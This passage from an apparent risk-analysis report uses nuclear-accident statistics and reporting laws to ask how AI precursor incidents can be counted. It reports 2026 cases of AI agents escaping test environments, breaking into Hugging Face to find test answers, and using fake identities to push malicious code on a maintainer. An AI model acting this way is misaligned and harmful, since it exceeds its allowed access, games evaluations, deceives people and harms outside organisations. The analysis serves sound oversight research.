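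They also tested whether the worst accidents belong to a separate class, which they call "dragon-kings". On a logarithmic scale of radiation released, most accidents followed a simple curve up to about level 5. Four (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym) clustered between 7 and 8, releasing at least a hundred times as much radiation as a level 5 accident. A model with a separate class for runaway disasters fitted significantly better (p = 0.04), but the test used only 15 accidents. The evidence was weaker for dollar losses, with p-values around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings, although the curved distribution of the 20 largest events weakens its tests.

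If the largest disasters form a separate class, extrapolating from small accidents underestimates their risk. Using a model with a heavier tail for the largest losses, Wheatley and colleagues estimate that a Fukushima-sized loss occurs about once in 75 years. With the single Pareto curve and the same accident rate, the estimate would be about once in 120 years. They warn that both the rate and the tail are very uncertain.

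Some nuclear experts think such estimates are impossible because the industry changes after each accident, so no two accidents happen at quite the same kind of plant. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in the losses of firms that also learn from their mistakes. Their data partly support this, since the distribution of losses in the 1980s was almost indistinguishable from the later distribution. The objection is stronger for AI because developers replace models within months, whereas reactors run for decades.

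### Which AI events could be precursors

A useful precursor must lie on a path to the catastrophe in question. For a loss of human control, candidates include an AI agent that gains unauthorized access, hides its actions from monitors or resists shutdown. For a catastrophic attack by people, candidates include serious attempts that a developer's filters blocked, or that failed because the attackers lacked a skill the next model may supply. Scam videos and invented legal citations make up much of the AI Incident Database but lie on neither path, so growth in its total count is weak evidence that catastrophe is becoming more or less likely.

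Wei and Heim divide incidents into harm events and near misses. The best candidates for precursors of catastrophe are also the least visible, because most are near misses that only the developer sees.

Even with a complete list of precursors, an analyst would still need to estimate the second factor in the sum, the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for an agent's monitors or for the people who review its work, and those rates may change with each model.

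### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026 several organisations disclosed events that look like precursors. OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had left an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three of four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems from a misconfigured test environment.

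The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its test systems that same week. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so this was not an escape, unlike OpenAI's case.

These events cannot yet show a trend, partly because the number of known cases depends on how hard people look. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. A wider search then found the fourth case, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. By 1 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in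 Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The known total grew sharply in ten weeks, but much of the growth came from searches of old records. Nobody had searched the records of earlier years with the same care, so cases from those years may have gone unnoticed.

The events are not independent either. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after finding a message board that other agents had set up. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in ten test runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. An analyst could count any of these as one event or as many. Anthropic's three incidents came from six test runs, and the OECD's monitor covers all three in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security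 During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic and AISI both published the number of runs they reviewed, so incident rates can be calculated. Agents acted outside their limits in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8 percent) and 6 of Anthropic's 141,006 (0.004 percent), a rate about 1,900 times lower. The gap reflects different tasks, permissions and definitions more than different models, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 appears in both sets. A change in how developers test could easily affect the measured rate more than a change in capability does.

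In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model continued after recognising that its target was real, the next recognised this but then persuaded itself otherwise, and the newest stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern hopeful but urges caution and calls for more testing. Even if a model's age made no difference, three models would fall into this order one time in six.

The disclosures are more useful for showing which barriers held. In AISI's most serious case, a human maintainer refused the malicious code even though the agent had used fake identities to press for approval. AISI writes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. If a more persuasive model could win over such a maintainer, the same number of attempts would carry a higher risk.

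### What reporting laws add

New laws require some developers to report such events. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

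This threshold excludes many precursors. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face intrusion met it. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services later told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The state's count could therefore omit the most informative event of the year.

Reports under SB 53 will still have some advantages over press-based records. Developers must file within 15 days, which shortens the delays that distort recent counts, and coverage won't depend on a journalist's interest. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, also accepts reports from the public and collects developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take the law's main purpose to be generating this kind of evidence.

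But Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require incident reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. A developer doesn't have to state the exposure (how many runs or hours of use preceded the incident) or how thoroughly it searched for other incidents. Anthropic's voluntary disclosure is more useful for estimating a rate than a report that meets only the legal minimum, because it gives the number of runs, 141,006.

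Outside researchers will see even less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Without model versions, an analyst can't compare one release with the next. If one year's summary lists no mass-casualty incidents, the upper bound on their rate is still 3 a year, which rules out almost nothing.

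The EU AI Act applies to more companies. Mengesha and colleagues explain that it covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, such as some used in healthcare, and with the most capable general-purpose models. But the reports go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them. The Act and its code of practice also require providers to monitor their systems after release. This monitoring could produce exposure data, but neither text prescribes a method for analysing it, so two providers' figures may not be comparable.

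Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US reporting systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Better reporting could therefore raise the count by only another 10 percent, and any larger increase has to come from more flights or more collisions per flight. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff. Wei and Heim note that systems designed for learning are usually separate from those designed for punishment, because the threat of fines can deter voluntary reporting. A count of AI near misses would probably need a similar separation, along with a record of how many runs each developer had searched.
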